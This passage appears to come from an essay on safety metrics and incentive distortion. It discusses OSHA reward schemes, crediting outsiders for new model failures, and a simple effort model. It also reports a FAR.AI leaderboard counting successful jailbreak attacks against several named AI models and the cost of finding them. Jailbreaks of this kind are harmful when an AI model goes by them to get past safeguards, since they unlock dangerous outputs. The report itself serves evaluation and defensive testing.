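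**Rewards for reporting problems.** The US workplace-safety regulator OSHA prefers incentives that encourage employees to take part in safety work. It suggests, for example, rewarding people for identifying hazards or helping to investigate near misses, and giving T-shirts to members of safety committees (Insurance Journal, *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?*, 2012). Unlike bonuses for low injury counts, these rewards give people a reason to report problems. They would work better if people were also protected from blame for honest mistakes, as in aviation.

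People can also game these rewards, for instance by filing many trivial reports. An AI company could give credit only for problems that its existing tests missed, and then add tests for them. Yu and colleagues suggest something similar for public benchmarks, where outsiders could submit new ways to make models fail and be credited by name once someone has checked them. Helping to fix a metric would then bring prestige to the people best able to game it.

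### When an imperfect measure is better than none

In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) considers metrics useful even though some distortion is unavoidable. Companies that stopped measuring safety would still measure customer numbers, how well the model wrote software and whether the launch was on time. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, safety would become the unmeasured task, and staff who wanted recognition would move towards work that managers could measure. Even a crude safety metric might correct some of that imbalance.

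The effect of recognition also depends on how much safety work people were already doing. In the earlier example, strong recognition reduced safety because the evaluator was already putting in 10 units of effort and dividing them well. If the evaluator had started with only 3 units on each task, safety would have been 6.9, and moving to 11 units of measured effort and 1 of unmeasured effort would have raised it to 8.6. The case for a rough metric is therefore stronger at companies that do little safety testing than in teams that already do it conscientiously.

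A test can also be more informative when a model fails than when it passes. In July 2026, FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models, looking for ones that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biological weapons. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports 448 such attacks against Grok 4.5 and 249 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

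These attacks combined techniques that were already public, so a model that resisted them might still be vulnerable to new ones. FAR.AI says that meeting its standard does not make a model secure. But a customer could use a model's failures to rule it out for sensitive work, and the developers could not reasonably blame hundreds of successful attacks on an obscure flaw in the test.

Companies can limit the distortion by setting a pass mark for such a test instead of ranking the results. Suppose the evaluator in the earlier example earns full recognition with 8 units of measured effort and gains nothing by doing more. If they still work 12 units in total, they have 4 left for dangers that nobody has thought to measure, and safety rises to 9.7.
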